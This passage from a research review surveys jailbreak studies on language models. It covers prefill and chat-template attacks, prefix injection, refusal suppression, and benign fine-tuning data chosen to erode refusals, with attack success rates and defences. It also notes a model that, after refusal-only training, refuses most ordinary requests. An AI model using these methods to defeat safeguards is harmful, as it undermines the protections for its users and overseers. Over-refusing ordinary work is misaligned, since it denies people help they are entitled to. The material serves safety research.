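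If so, a required format could cause trouble beyond the opening of a response. A fixed field name halfway through a JSON object also puts words into the response that the model did not choose. It is unclear whether a field name is enough to turn a refusal into an answer, since the text inserted in this experiment was part of a harmful answer and Lyu and colleagues did not test formats.

### Prefilling on recent models

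The early experiments used models that few people would now choose. In February 2026, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine ran a far larger test on 50 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*). Prefilling matters most for these models because whoever runs one controls the decoder and can write the start of any response.

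The researchers used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested 23 strategies for writing the forced opening of a response, with five versions of each. Two judge models scored the responses without seeing that opening. A response counted only if both judges rated it harmful and one of them also rated it as strong practical help. A strategy succeeded on a request if any of its five versions did. For comparison, each model also received every request 115 times without prefilling, the same number of attempts as with it.

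On five of six large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of the requests. When the attacker could try every strategy, the rate on those five was close to 100%. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family they did worse. However, even without a forced opening, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 tries, so for that model prefilling mostly saved the attacker time.

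Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, was the exception among the six. The best single strategy worked on about 32% of requests, and all strategies combined worked on 75%. GPT-OSS-120B, another reasoning model, was also fairly resistant when the forced text went at the start of its reasoning, where all strategies combined worked on 25% of requests. Its rate of over 90% comes from a setup that skipped the reasoning stage. Reasoning gives a model a chance to reconsider after a bad start, which may be why these two were more resistant.

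Some of these figures probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. Struppek and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's reasoning contained detailed harmful text, even when the final answer refused, which happened often in several of the reasoning models. They also used only automated judges and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

A changed opening is not always enough, and its success depends partly on what it says. Averaged over the six models, openings that only expressed agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while those that also named the topic succeeded on 47.1%. Recent models can apparently often recover from a bare phrase of agreement, but they have more trouble when the forced words have already begun to address the harmful subject. Lyu and colleagues' explanation fits these results better than the strict version in which only the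 first few tokens matter.

Commercial models differ widely in how well they resist prefilling, where the user writes the beginning of the model's response. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues prefilled responses from several models through their public interfaces. On the same harmful requests, more than 75% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses were unsafe, compared with 3.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, even though Claude's interface supported prefilling. So a model can resist short prefills, but longer ones may still work. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a prefill of 100 tokens from a harmful answer.

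### The chat template is a format too

Every chat model learns at least one strict format, the chat template, which is a fixed layout of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. Developers put all their instruction and safety data into this layout. In *ChatBug* (2025), Jiang, Xu and colleagues pointed out that models are trained to follow the template, but users don't have to. Someone with enough control over the input can leave the markers out, or write past them into the space reserved for the model's response, which amounts to prefilling.

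The researchers tested eight models, all now old, on 520 harmful instructions and used a moderation model as one of their judges. It classified none of Llama 3 8B's answers as harmful with the normal template, but 50.0% with the template's markers removed. For GPT-3.5, the rate rose from 6.3% to 76.9%. Forcing the opening of Llama 3's answers raised its rate to between 84% and 94%.

Swapping Llama 3's template for one from a different developer had almost no effect, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.2%. Its refusals therefore depended on the input looking like a conversation in which it was the model's turn to speak, not on the exact markers used in training. But for Vicuna, a weaker open model, a foreign template raised the ASR from 3.7% to 37.9%.

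Zhang and colleagues found that the template can also bring a refusal back. They forced models partway into a harmful answer and then inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn. Most well-aligned models stopped and refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 forced tokens. They detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which is a crude test. But they also found that a simple classifier, using the model's internal activity at the inserted marker, could distinguish harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy.

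The models could evidently still detect the harm. Training had taught them to act on it at one point in the layout, just after the marker, and the forced text moved the output past that point. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) calls alignment shallow in a different sense, that the decision to refuse depends on a narrow signal of harm and leaves most of the model's moral knowledge unused. On either account, the model has the knowledge it needs, but training connected it poorly to refusal.

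Safety training takes place inside a format, the template, and the model learns to refuse as part of that format. The template therefore both protects the model and creates the weakness, which can arise without extra training on JSON or word limits.

Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna on examples of these attacks paired with safe responses, and measured how much helpfulness it lost. After 20 passes through the data, the ASR was between 0% and 6.4% for every attack they tried, whereas forced openings had previously reached 89%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness in conversation, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Five passes lowered the score less, to 6.15, but left an ASR of up to 33%. A defence that changed only the decoding, not the weights, lowered the score more, to 5.93, and barely reduced the success of forced openings.

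The loss of helpfulness that Jiang and colleagues call significant is about 4%, on one benchmark, for one weak model. The test attacks were also of the same kinds as the training examples, so the repair might work less well against new kinds. There are other training fixes for the early tokens, and at least some of them have very little downside.

### Does prefilling say anything about obedience?

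Prefilling fixes the start of the model's response, so it can't show whether the model would follow a format request or refuse. In the formula from the competition case, prefilling sets $f$, the probability that the model obeys the format rule, to 1. It then measures $r_1$, the probability that the model still refuses after obeying, for one particular rule that dictates an agreeable opening. Two models could have identical results under prefilling even if one always obeyed such a rule and the other never did.

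The shallow alignment explanation is thus a claim about $r_1$, while the competing objectives explanation is mainly about $f$, and both can be true. For the invented safety-trained model in the table, $r_1$ is 4%. If that model obeyed a request for an affirmative opening 20% of the time, and otherwise refused 99% of the time, it would give harmful answers to about 20% of requests. If it obeyed 60% of the time, it would give harmful answers to about 58%. Deeper safety training that raised $r_1$ to 90% would reduce that to about 6%, even if the model still obeyed 60% of the time.

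Prefix injection is the attack where both factors matter. Shallow alignment explains what happens after the model writes the opening phrase, and why a neutral greeting worked less well than an agreeable opening in Wei and colleagues' control test. A greeting also uses up the first few tokens, but a refusal can follow it naturally. Shallow alignment also explains rules against refusal wording, since they forbid the few words on which the refusal depends.

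Shallow safety training does not explain why a model complies when asked to begin with an agreeable phrase. Wei and colleagues' version of prefix injection drew no harmful answers from Claude v1.3. Jiang and colleagues' most effective forced openings drew harmful answers from the later Claude 2.1 on more than 80% of requests. The comparison is rough because the models and requests differed. Still, the results are what one would expect from models that decline to write an agreeable opening but can't recover when someone else writes it for them.

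Li and colleagues offer a better controlled comparison. They generated short passages that began to reason towards a harmful answer, then placed the same kind of passage either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's response, in 32 open models. With reasoning turned off, the passage raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points in the prompt and by 41.4 points in the response. With reasoning on, the increases were 2.8 and 34.6 points. But the passage in the prompt didn't tell the model to begin its response with a given phrase, as prefix injection does, so the small increases are weak evidence about prefix injection. When Li and colleagues compared 56 prompt-only jailbreaks, prefix injection and refusal suppression were among the most effective on recent models.

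Carrying $r_1$ over from prefilling to requested openings is also a problem because a model that writes an opening by itself is in a different state from one that had the opening forced on it. In Dai and Patel's experiment, Llama often refused after an agreeable opening, while Gemma almost never did. Prefilling may exaggerate the harm that a requested opening does for a model like Llama and understate it for a model like Gemma, which writes the opening only when it is already going to comply.

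### Openings that training puts there

Someone can force the opening of a model's response or request it. Training could also give the model a habitual opening that replaces its refusal. This third possibility falls between the other two and matters most for the effects of format training.

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this in small reasoning models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all their responses to harmful requests began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even those that ended in a refusal. An internal signal associated with refusal dropped at that first token, whereas it stayed strong in ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families.

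Yang and colleagues then forced the models to start with the single word "Safety" instead. The ASR fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a 7-billion-parameter one. The first word clearly affects what these models do next, but the habit of saying "Okay" may not be what made them unsafe. Training on reasoning changed much else besides the opening, and in the 8-billion model the signal also dropped on harmless requests. Every replacement opening mentioned safety, so the improvement may have come from the reminder rather than the absence of "Okay". *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also reports that in some reasoning models the refusal signal drops sharply at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, so the weak point is not always the first token.

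The two accounts predict that different kinds of format training will make a model easier to jailbreak. If format rules and refusals compete, training a model to obey any format rule strictly, even a word limit or a closing phrase, could make it more likely to put that rule ahead of a refusal. If shallow safety training is the main fault, training on those rules should do little harm, because the model can still open with a refusal. The risk should come from formats that set the first tokens, such as a fixed opening phrase or a JSON object, and be greatest where the required opening reads like the start of an answer. An experiment could test the two accounts by training one copy of a model on opening phrases and another on closing phrases, then giving both the same harmful requests.

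## Does learning a format make harmful requests in that format succeed?

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of a model on harmless lists and others on harmless poems, then gave every copy the same harmful requests in each format. Each copy became much easier to jailbreak in the format it was trained on. This is the most direct evidence that learning a format can weaken refusals, although the formats were writing styles, most of which a short program could not check.

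### Harmful requests with and without their style wording

Many harmful requests in standard safety tests specify the form of the answer as well as its content. In a harmless request such as "write a blog post about loft insulation", "write a blog post about" sets the style and "loft insulation" is the topic. Before training any models, Xiao and colleagues asked whether style wording affects refusals when the topic is harmful.

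They took requests from seven published test sets and had GPT-4o cut each one down to its core phrase, using only words from the original. They dropped the 4% that GPT-4o could not shorten, which left 2,134 requests in two versions. They sent both versions to 36 safety-trained models, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The quantity of interest was the difference in attack success rate (ASR):

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \text{ASR}(\text{style wording} + \text{harmful phrase}) - \text{ASR}(\text{harmful phrase alone})$$

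The style wording raised the attack success rate for 32 of the 36 models. Mistral models had the largest increases, followed by DeepSeek, OLMo and Qwen models and GPT-4o-mini. The increase was small in the Gemma and Llama families, and for some models the style wording lowered the rate. Neither model size nor release date predicted the change.

These results may overstate the effect of style, because removing the style wording often also removes the request. For example, one test question asks how to commit a violent act, but its shortened version only names the act. A model may respond to a bare phrase by asking what the user wants, which counts as a failed attack even though the model hasn't refused. Some shortened versions also lost details of the request, such as what equipment the user has.

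A smaller test avoids much of this problem. Xiao and colleagues put each of 50 harmful phrases into six style requests and again compared the results with those for the bare phrases.

| Style requested | Average change in ASR across 36 models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 |
| Code function | +3.5 |
| Legal document | +5.1 |
| Poem | +10.2 |
| News story | +13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 |

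All six styles turn the phrase into a proper request, but asking for a list added only 1.5 points to the attack success rate (ASR), so the larger increases probably come from the styles themselves. Lists and code are the easiest of the six for a program to check, and they had the least effect. Shakespearean English, which no short program could check, raised the ASR of 31 models. *Say It Differently* (2025) reworded harmful requests in various tones without requiring any output format, and in several cases the ASR rose by more than 50 points, which suggests that an unusual tone alone can raise the ASR.

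### Clues from attention and training data

Xiao and colleagues looked for reasons why style wording affects some models more than others. They first examined attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token should influence its processing of the others. For each request, they compared the average attention on the style tokens $S$ with the average on the harmful tokens $M$:

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} a_t \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} a_t$$

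Here $a_t$ is the attention that token $t$ receives across the whole model. Models with a higher $d$ tended to have larger increases in ASR, with a rank correlation of 0.456, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. Squaring the correlation gives 0.21, so attention accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking.

Attention is a weak explanation for why style wording raises the attack success rate. On a set of unethical medical requests, style wording raised the rate for 34 of the 36 models, but the correlation with attention disappeared because the models' attention was split almost equally between the two parts of the request. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour at all. The length of the style wording mattered even less, with a correlation of 0.129.

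Their second clue came from OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They counted how often pairs of neighbouring words in the style wording appeared in OLMo's instruction data. The pairs were more common there when the style wording had raised the ASR than when the attack had failed. OLMo may have learned to comply with phrasings that appeared in thousands of harmless requests. But common phrasings are also the clearest ways to ask for something, so they might work on any model. Only an experiment that changes the training data can separate these explanations.

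### Training copies of one model on different styles

For that experiment, Xiao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, excluding any about lists or poems. They prepared six versions of each instruction. One kept the original wording, so this set had a mix of styles, and one had no style wording. The other four added a request for a list or a poem, placed before or after the task. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each version.

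The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of the five styled sets, leaving out the unstyled one, and tested every copy on all six versions of the 2,134 harmful phrases. The underlying tasks were the same in every training set, so differences between the copies should come from the style requests and the answers written to fit them.

The ASR rose for every combination of training and testing styles, as it would if further training wore away refusals. But it rose sharply where the styles matched, which suggests that the models also learned to treat a particular style as a sign of a harmless request. This jump became prominent after only about 400 examples.

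Training on lists weakened safety the most overall, including on harmful requests in other styles, and training on mixed styles weakened it the least. Putting the style request before or after the task made little difference. That comparison only changed the order of the instruction, so it doesn't test the shallow alignment account's prediction that formats that control the first words of an answer are the most dangerous.

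Two further checks support the conclusion that the practised style caused the sharp rise. Most of the rise disappeared when the researchers replaced more of the styled examples with unstyled versions of the same tasks. The second check suggests that the model had learned something about being asked for a list, and wasn't just reacting to exact words. Harmful requests for lists still had a much higher ASR when they were worded differently from the training examples. The increase was much smaller for requests that shared an opening word with those examples but didn't ask for a list.

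### How large the effect is, and how far it spreads

The researchers later trained three models on 10,000 examples of each of six styles. The table shows how much ASR changed, in percentage points, when they tested each model in the style it had just been trained on.

| Style practised and tested | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
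| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |
| Code function | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |

Each figure compares one model before and after training, using the same judge and identically worded harmful requests, so the bare-phrase problem doesn't affect these comparisons. The ASR rose in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception was Qwen on Shakespearean requests, at least half of which it was already answering before training.

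The rise in attack success rate (ASR) varied widely between models. Gemma's ASR barely changed after training on news stories or code. The ASR of a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose by only 6.3 points after news training and 1.3 points after legal training, though it may already have been too high to rise much.

Xiao and colleagues tested the news-trained and legal-trained copies of Llama on other versions of the harmful requests to see how far the damage spread.

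| Change in Llama's ASR, in percentage points | After news training | After legal training |
|---|---|---|
| In the practised style | +34.2 | +56.7 |
| In the original wording | +0.8 | +52.3 |
| Average over six styles | +1.6 | +56.3 |

News training weakened refusals almost only in the news-story format. If the six styles in the average include news, as they appear to, the average ASR across the other five must have fallen slightly. Legal training raised the ASR by about the same amount whatever the format. Only the news result clearly shows a model learning a format and then answering harmful requests in that format. The legal result looks more like a general loss of safety, which many kinds of further training can cause.

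Larger gains in a style did not consistently come with larger losses of refusals. One measure of quality is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4o's on harmless tasks in the practised style. Legal training raised Gemma's score by only 3.1 points but its attack success rate (ASR) by 43.7. Training on Shakespearean English raised Qwen's score by 12.2 points while its ASR fell. If format skill and refusal competed directly, larger gains in skill should usually have led to fewer refusals. This is only a rough test, since the score measures answer quality, not how reliably the model follows the style request.

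The training data contained no refusals in any style, because the researchers had filtered out answers that mentioned safety. When they added 50 refusals in the trained style to the 10,000 examples, a method they call SafeStyle, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below its original level in all 18 cases. So the damage seems to come from training the model on a format using only requests it should answer, and learning the format may not itself be harmful.

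### Why harmless lists do so much damage

The finding that lists did the most damage in the smaller experiment had a precedent. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) searched public instruction data for the harmless examples that most weaken refusals. Before further training, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the paper's 520 harmful instructions. Training it on 100 random Alpaca examples raised its ASR to 13.0%. Training it instead on 100 harmless examples chosen by the paper's best method raised its ASR to 71.0%, slightly higher than the 65.8% produced by 100 openly harmful examples.

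Their methods looked for harmless examples that resembled harmful ones from the model's point of view. One compared the model's internal state at the end of each example. The other compared the changes that each example would make to the weights. Suppose that training takes one small step of size $\eta$ on a harmless example $z$, which changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The loss $\ell$ on a harmful example $z'$ then falls by approximately

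$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta) \rangle$$

The term in angle brackets is large when training on either example moves the weights in the same direction, so learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful answer more likely. He et al. calculated it from only the first ten tokens of each answer, since those usually show whether the model is refusing.

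Both methods' selections included many lists or maths problems, although neither method selected for format. All the examples that the first method picked from Alpaca were lists. The second method's top 100 included 45 requests for lists when the harmful examples concerned illegal activities, and 32 maths problems or unit conversions when the harmful examples concerned hate speech.

The researchers then tested these formats directly, again with 100 harmless Alpaca examples at a time.

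| Training examples | ASR after training |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Maths | 56.3% |
| Random, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that format matters. He et al. kept the instructions the same and changed only the layout of the answers, and the attack success rate rose by more than 40 points. Sometimes they only added "1." to the start of an answer. This changes the first token, where a refusal would normally begin, so the result fits the shallow alignment account well.

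This result is weaker evidence about obedience to format rules, because the original instructions had not asked for lists. The model was learning to begin its answers as lists whatever the user asked for, much as some reasoning models learn to begin with "Okay". Unrequested lists may have done more damage than requested ones because a model trained to write lists only on request is less likely to begin other answers with them. But the two sets of examples also covered different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

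### Format or similarity to harmful data?

The rewriting test shows that format can make a model less safe even when the tasks stay the same. He and colleagues also compared training problems in roughly the same format and found that similarity to harmful data still mattered. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Training on the 100 problems most similar to harmful examples gave an ASR of 53.4%, compared with 41.0% for random problems and 19.4% for the least similar. All three sets left the model about equally good at maths. The exact gaps are uncertain because the results for the random and least similar problems varied widely between runs.

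Similarity to harmful examples was also a poor guide by itself. When the researchers ranked Alpaca examples by the second method using only harmful examples for comparison, the least similar 100 gave an ASR of 53.1% and the most similar 46.6%, the reverse of what they expected. The ranking worked only when they also took account of how similar each example was to a refusal:

$$\text{score}(z) = \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

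Here $g(z)$ is the direction in which an example pushes the weights, and $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average directions for harmful answers and for refusals. Training on the 100 examples that ranked highest by this score gave an ASR of 66.5%, and training on the 100 that ranked lowest gave 3.8%. Harmless data therefore seem dangerous when they push the model both towards harmful answers and away from refusals.

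Format and similarity to harmful data are probably not independent causes. Answers to harmful how-to questions often come as numbered steps, so a harmless list may resemble harmful data partly because of its layout. On He and colleagues' measure, lists were more similar to harmful data than GSM8K problems or random examples were. But training on random GSM8K problems did about as much damage as training on lists, so the measure doesn't capture everything that makes a format risky.

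Another possible cause is similarity among the training examples. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) identified damaging examples without using any harmful data. They sorted Alpaca into 20 groups according to the model's internal representations, and each group contained a different question format. Training on 100 examples from a group of list questions did 15.7% more damage than training on 100 selected by He and colleagues' method. Hsiung and colleagues think a model overfits when all its training examples are alike, and loses its refusals as a result.

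This would help explain why mixed styles did the least damage in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. But the group Hsiung and colleagues chose from Alpaca consisted of lists, so the damage could have come from the list format rather than the similarity of the examples. They also varied how closely a model's safety data resembled the list examples, which made little difference. After list training, 74.3% of answers were harmful when the safety data were most similar and 71.7% when they were least similar.

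### From styles to strict rules

These results may not carry over to strict format compliance, because none of the experiments trained a model on a JSON schema or a required phrase. Xiao and colleagues' list requests did not specify a number of items or an exact syntax. Some of the Alpaca requests in He and colleagues' tests asked for a set number of items, but many did not. A program could check whether an answer is a list, but no program checked or rewarded the answers during training. In the larger runs, lists and code, the two styles closest to checkable rules, raised the ASR less than legal documents did in all three models, so stricter or more checkable formats are not necessarily more dangerous.

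The models these researchers trained were also all small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Gemma, the largest of Xiao and colleagues' three, was the least affected in most styles, but it comes from a different family, so its size may not be the reason. These experiments don't show how a leading model of late 2026 would respond to the same training.

Using models as judges is another weakness. In the survey of 36 models, two specialised safety models broadly agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts, scoring 0.77 and 0.86 for agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, all three judges could share the same bias. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that judging models give style more weight than factual accuracy or safety, and *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that restyling an answer without changing its content can reverse a safety judge's verdict. Judges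 may also count a poem or a code function about a harmful goal as a success even if it contains little practical help.

This bias probably can't explain most of the rise after training, since the same judge assessed answers in the same requested style before and after. It could still distort comparisons between styles, such as legal documents and lists. Having people check a sample of the answers for practical harm would help settle this.

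### Length limits and forbidden words

Few studies have measured how typical verifiable constraints, such as length limits and keyword rules, affect refusals. None of the studies described here trained a model to obey such rules and then tested whether it still refused harmful requests.

The best-known figures on the effect of forbidding words come from the refusal suppression attack that Wei and colleagues tested. It combined a list of forbidden words with bans on apologies, disclaimers and negative remarks, so the effect of the word list alone is unknown. The list also targeted words common in refusals, and a ban on unrelated words would probably be much less effective.

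The evidence is even thinner for length rules. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), a report on an attack competition, describes a team that added a length rule to a working attack. Successes rose from 125 to 139 out of 150 on one small model and from 126 to 142 on another. There is no figure for the length rule alone.

In *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) at the company HydroX AI cut off DeepSeek-R1's output after 256, 512 or about 8,000 tokens, without instructing the model to be brief. Shorter outputs tended to get lower safety scores, but for some attacks longer outputs were less safe. These results are weak evidence about the effect of obeying a word limit, because a reasoning model cut off after 256 tokens may not have reached the point where it would answer or refuse.

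The closest evidence on training comes from *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers were looking for harmless training examples that damage a model's safety, and over 90% of the examples their first method picked had very short answers. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 harmless examples with answers of different lengths. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens made the model much more harmful and sharply reduced its refusals. They attribute this to shallow alignment, because an answer that short trains the model only on the tokens where a refusal would begin.

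The retrained model's answers to harmful questions were also only a word or two long, which limited the practical harm. As with He and colleagues' rewritten lists, the model had picked up a habit from its training answers and had not learned to follow an instruction. Heavy training on a rule that demands one-word answers, using only harmless requests, might have a similar effect. There is little reason to expect the same damage from a 100-word limit, because it leaves plenty of room to refuse.

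## Is the format at fault, or any further fine-tuning?

Further training on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals, even when the data follow no particular format. A rise in the attack success rate (ASR) after format training may therefore have nothing to do with the format. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence of this weakening in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Their team overlaps with the one behind the paper on shallow alignment.

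### Ordinary data and training for obedience

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and on Dolly, another public set of instructions and answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Each model went through the data once and then received 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got the worst score.

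| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning can weaken safety. A model may forget some of its safety training while learning something else, which could happen with any new data. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training on data that reward only helpfulness makes the model less harmless. The second explanation is close to Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives, and it would mean that format training is partly at fault, because it rewards only compliance.

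A separate experiment in the same paper comes closer to compliance training. The researchers wrote 10 examples that gave the model a new identity as an agent that always obeys. In some, the model restated this identity, and in others it gave a fixed, agreeable opening and then carried out a harmless instruction. None of the examples contained anything harmful, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them.

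After ten passes through these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 87.3% of the harmful instructions, and Llama to 68.2%. With the same system prompt, both had scored 0% before training, so the prompt alone did not cause these answers. Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to answer many kinds of questions, whereas these 10 examples teach it to put obedience first. A reward for meeting every format rule might have a similar effect.

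But the examples also taught the model to open its replies agreeably, which would be enough to defeat a shallow refusal even if the model hadn't learned to obey. The tests also used the same system prompt and phrasing as the training, so the model may have learned to comply only in that role.

A later test of the same data on newer models found almost no effect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Offset Learning*, 2026) trained three small Llama and Qwen models on it and scored their answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. The averages on one standard test set were between 1.00 and 1.26. Newer safety training may resist this kind of data better, but the difference could also come from a gentler training method or from testing without the obedient role, since Wang and colleagues describe a single fixed procedure for all their models.

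### Does the choice of harmless data matter?

If any further fine-tuning makes models easier to jailbreak, even carefully chosen harmless data should weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two copies that they had already given extra refusal training, one with 256 examples and the other with 10,000. They ranked Alpaca examples by how similar each one's effect on the weights was to that of harmful examples. Then they trained each model on the 100 least similar, which should have conflicted least with safety.

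The attack success rate still rose to between 52.7% and 54.6%, from 6.2% for the ordinary model and 0% for the two copies. Training on 100 random examples raised it to between 63.4% and 83.0%. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict with safety makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

The ranking method may explain much of this. He et al. could pick out safe data only when their ranking also considered how closely each example resembled a refusal. Guo et al. describe a simpler ranking that used only harmful examples, so the data they chose as low in conflict may not have been especially safe. Guo et al. also tried Guan et al.'s selection method, and its lowest-ranked examples gave between 61.8% and 70.6%.

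Better evidence that the data matter comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, a different team from the one behind *Any-Depth Alignment*. They looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to complying with a harmful request. For 100 harmful requests $x_i$, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, they calculated

$$v = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i} h(x_i, y_i^{\text{accept}}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i} h(x_i, y_i^{\text{refuse}})$$

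Here $h$ is the model's average activity, at one chosen layer, over the tokens of an answer. They then scored each harmless training example by how much further its answer lay in that direction than the answer the model would have given by itself:

$$\text{score}(x) = \big(h(x, y_{\text{training}}) - h(x, y_{\text{model}})\big) \cdot v$$

They used the end of the prompt to approximate the second term, so that they didn't have to generate an answer for every example. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one test set after training on 1,000 examples chosen in different ways.

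| Training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Lowest scores | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Random | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| Highest scores | 63.8% | 91.0% |

Fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring examples lowered the attack success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of three models, two datasets and three test sets. Further fine-tuning therefore doesn't always weaken refusals, and whether it does can depend on which harmless data is used.

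Some of the high-scoring "harmless" data were questionable, such as a Dolly example that explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. More broadly, open-ended questions and brainstorming were common among the high scorers, while classification, information extraction and answering from a given passage dominated the low scorers. Programs often require the answers to extraction and classification tasks as JSON, so training on such tasks might be fairly safe. The study didn't test this, and the tasks themselves may have mattered more than the format of the answers.

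High-scoring answers also tended to be longer, whereas Guan and colleagues found that very short answers caused the damage, so length alone is evidently a poor predictor of damage.

### What changes inside the model

Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after harmless fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but on harmful requests it had moved towards compliance. The model could apparently still detect harm but had become more willing to help anyway.

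This evidence doesn't establish that training a model to obey format rules makes it obey everything, though it seems consistent with that idea. Zhang and colleagues compared their direction with a judge model's ratings of compliance, which was defined to include meeting formatting requirements, and found correlations above 0.9. But the rated answers were mostly paired acceptances and refusals, so that difference alone could explain the correlations. Testing whether obeying a format moves a model in the same direction would require comparing harmless answers that follow a format with harmless answers that ignore it.

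Guo and colleagues explain the damage by the sensitivity of refusals to small changes in the weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the resulting change in the model's responses to harmful requests is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher matrix, describes how sensitive those responses are to a change in each direction. The value is the same for $\Delta\theta$ and $-\Delta\theta$, so moving the weights either way along a sensitive direction has an effect. Training data therefore don't need to resemble harmful data to disturb refusals. This is the best argument for general drift as a cause. However, the formula gives only the size of the change. It can't say whether the model will refuse less or more, and the lowest-scoring data in *DataShield* mostly made models refuse more.

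After training on 100 harmless examples, the maximum sensitivity in one part of the model's last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only about 1.2-fold for science questions. A signal for refusing still built up through the layers, but a signal for complying overtook it.

Guo and colleagues then copied the last layer's activity at the first token of the answer from the model before training into the model after training. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. The result does little to identify what caused the change, because a model computes its output almost directly from its last layer, so nearly any cause would give a similar figure.

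After the model was trained on 100 harmless examples, just ten refusal examples brought the ASR back to 0%, which fits the idea that the model had retained its knowledge of harm. Forcing it to begin with an apology also cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in one of the copies with extra refusal training.

An ASR of 0% can be misleading, though, because a model that refuses everything also scores 0%. Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on harmless instructions paired only with refusals. When every answer was the same refusal, the model refused all the ordinary requests they tried, and with more varied refusals it still refused 66.5% of them. Guo and colleagues checked that general knowledge survived the recovery, but they used standard multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, which might not show whether the model had started refusing ordinary requests.

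### Harmless requests that a model would refuse

Wang and colleagues propose a more specific cause. A model sometimes refuses a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. Training the model on a helpful answer to that request replaces the refusal with compliance, and this change may extend to requests that really are harmful.

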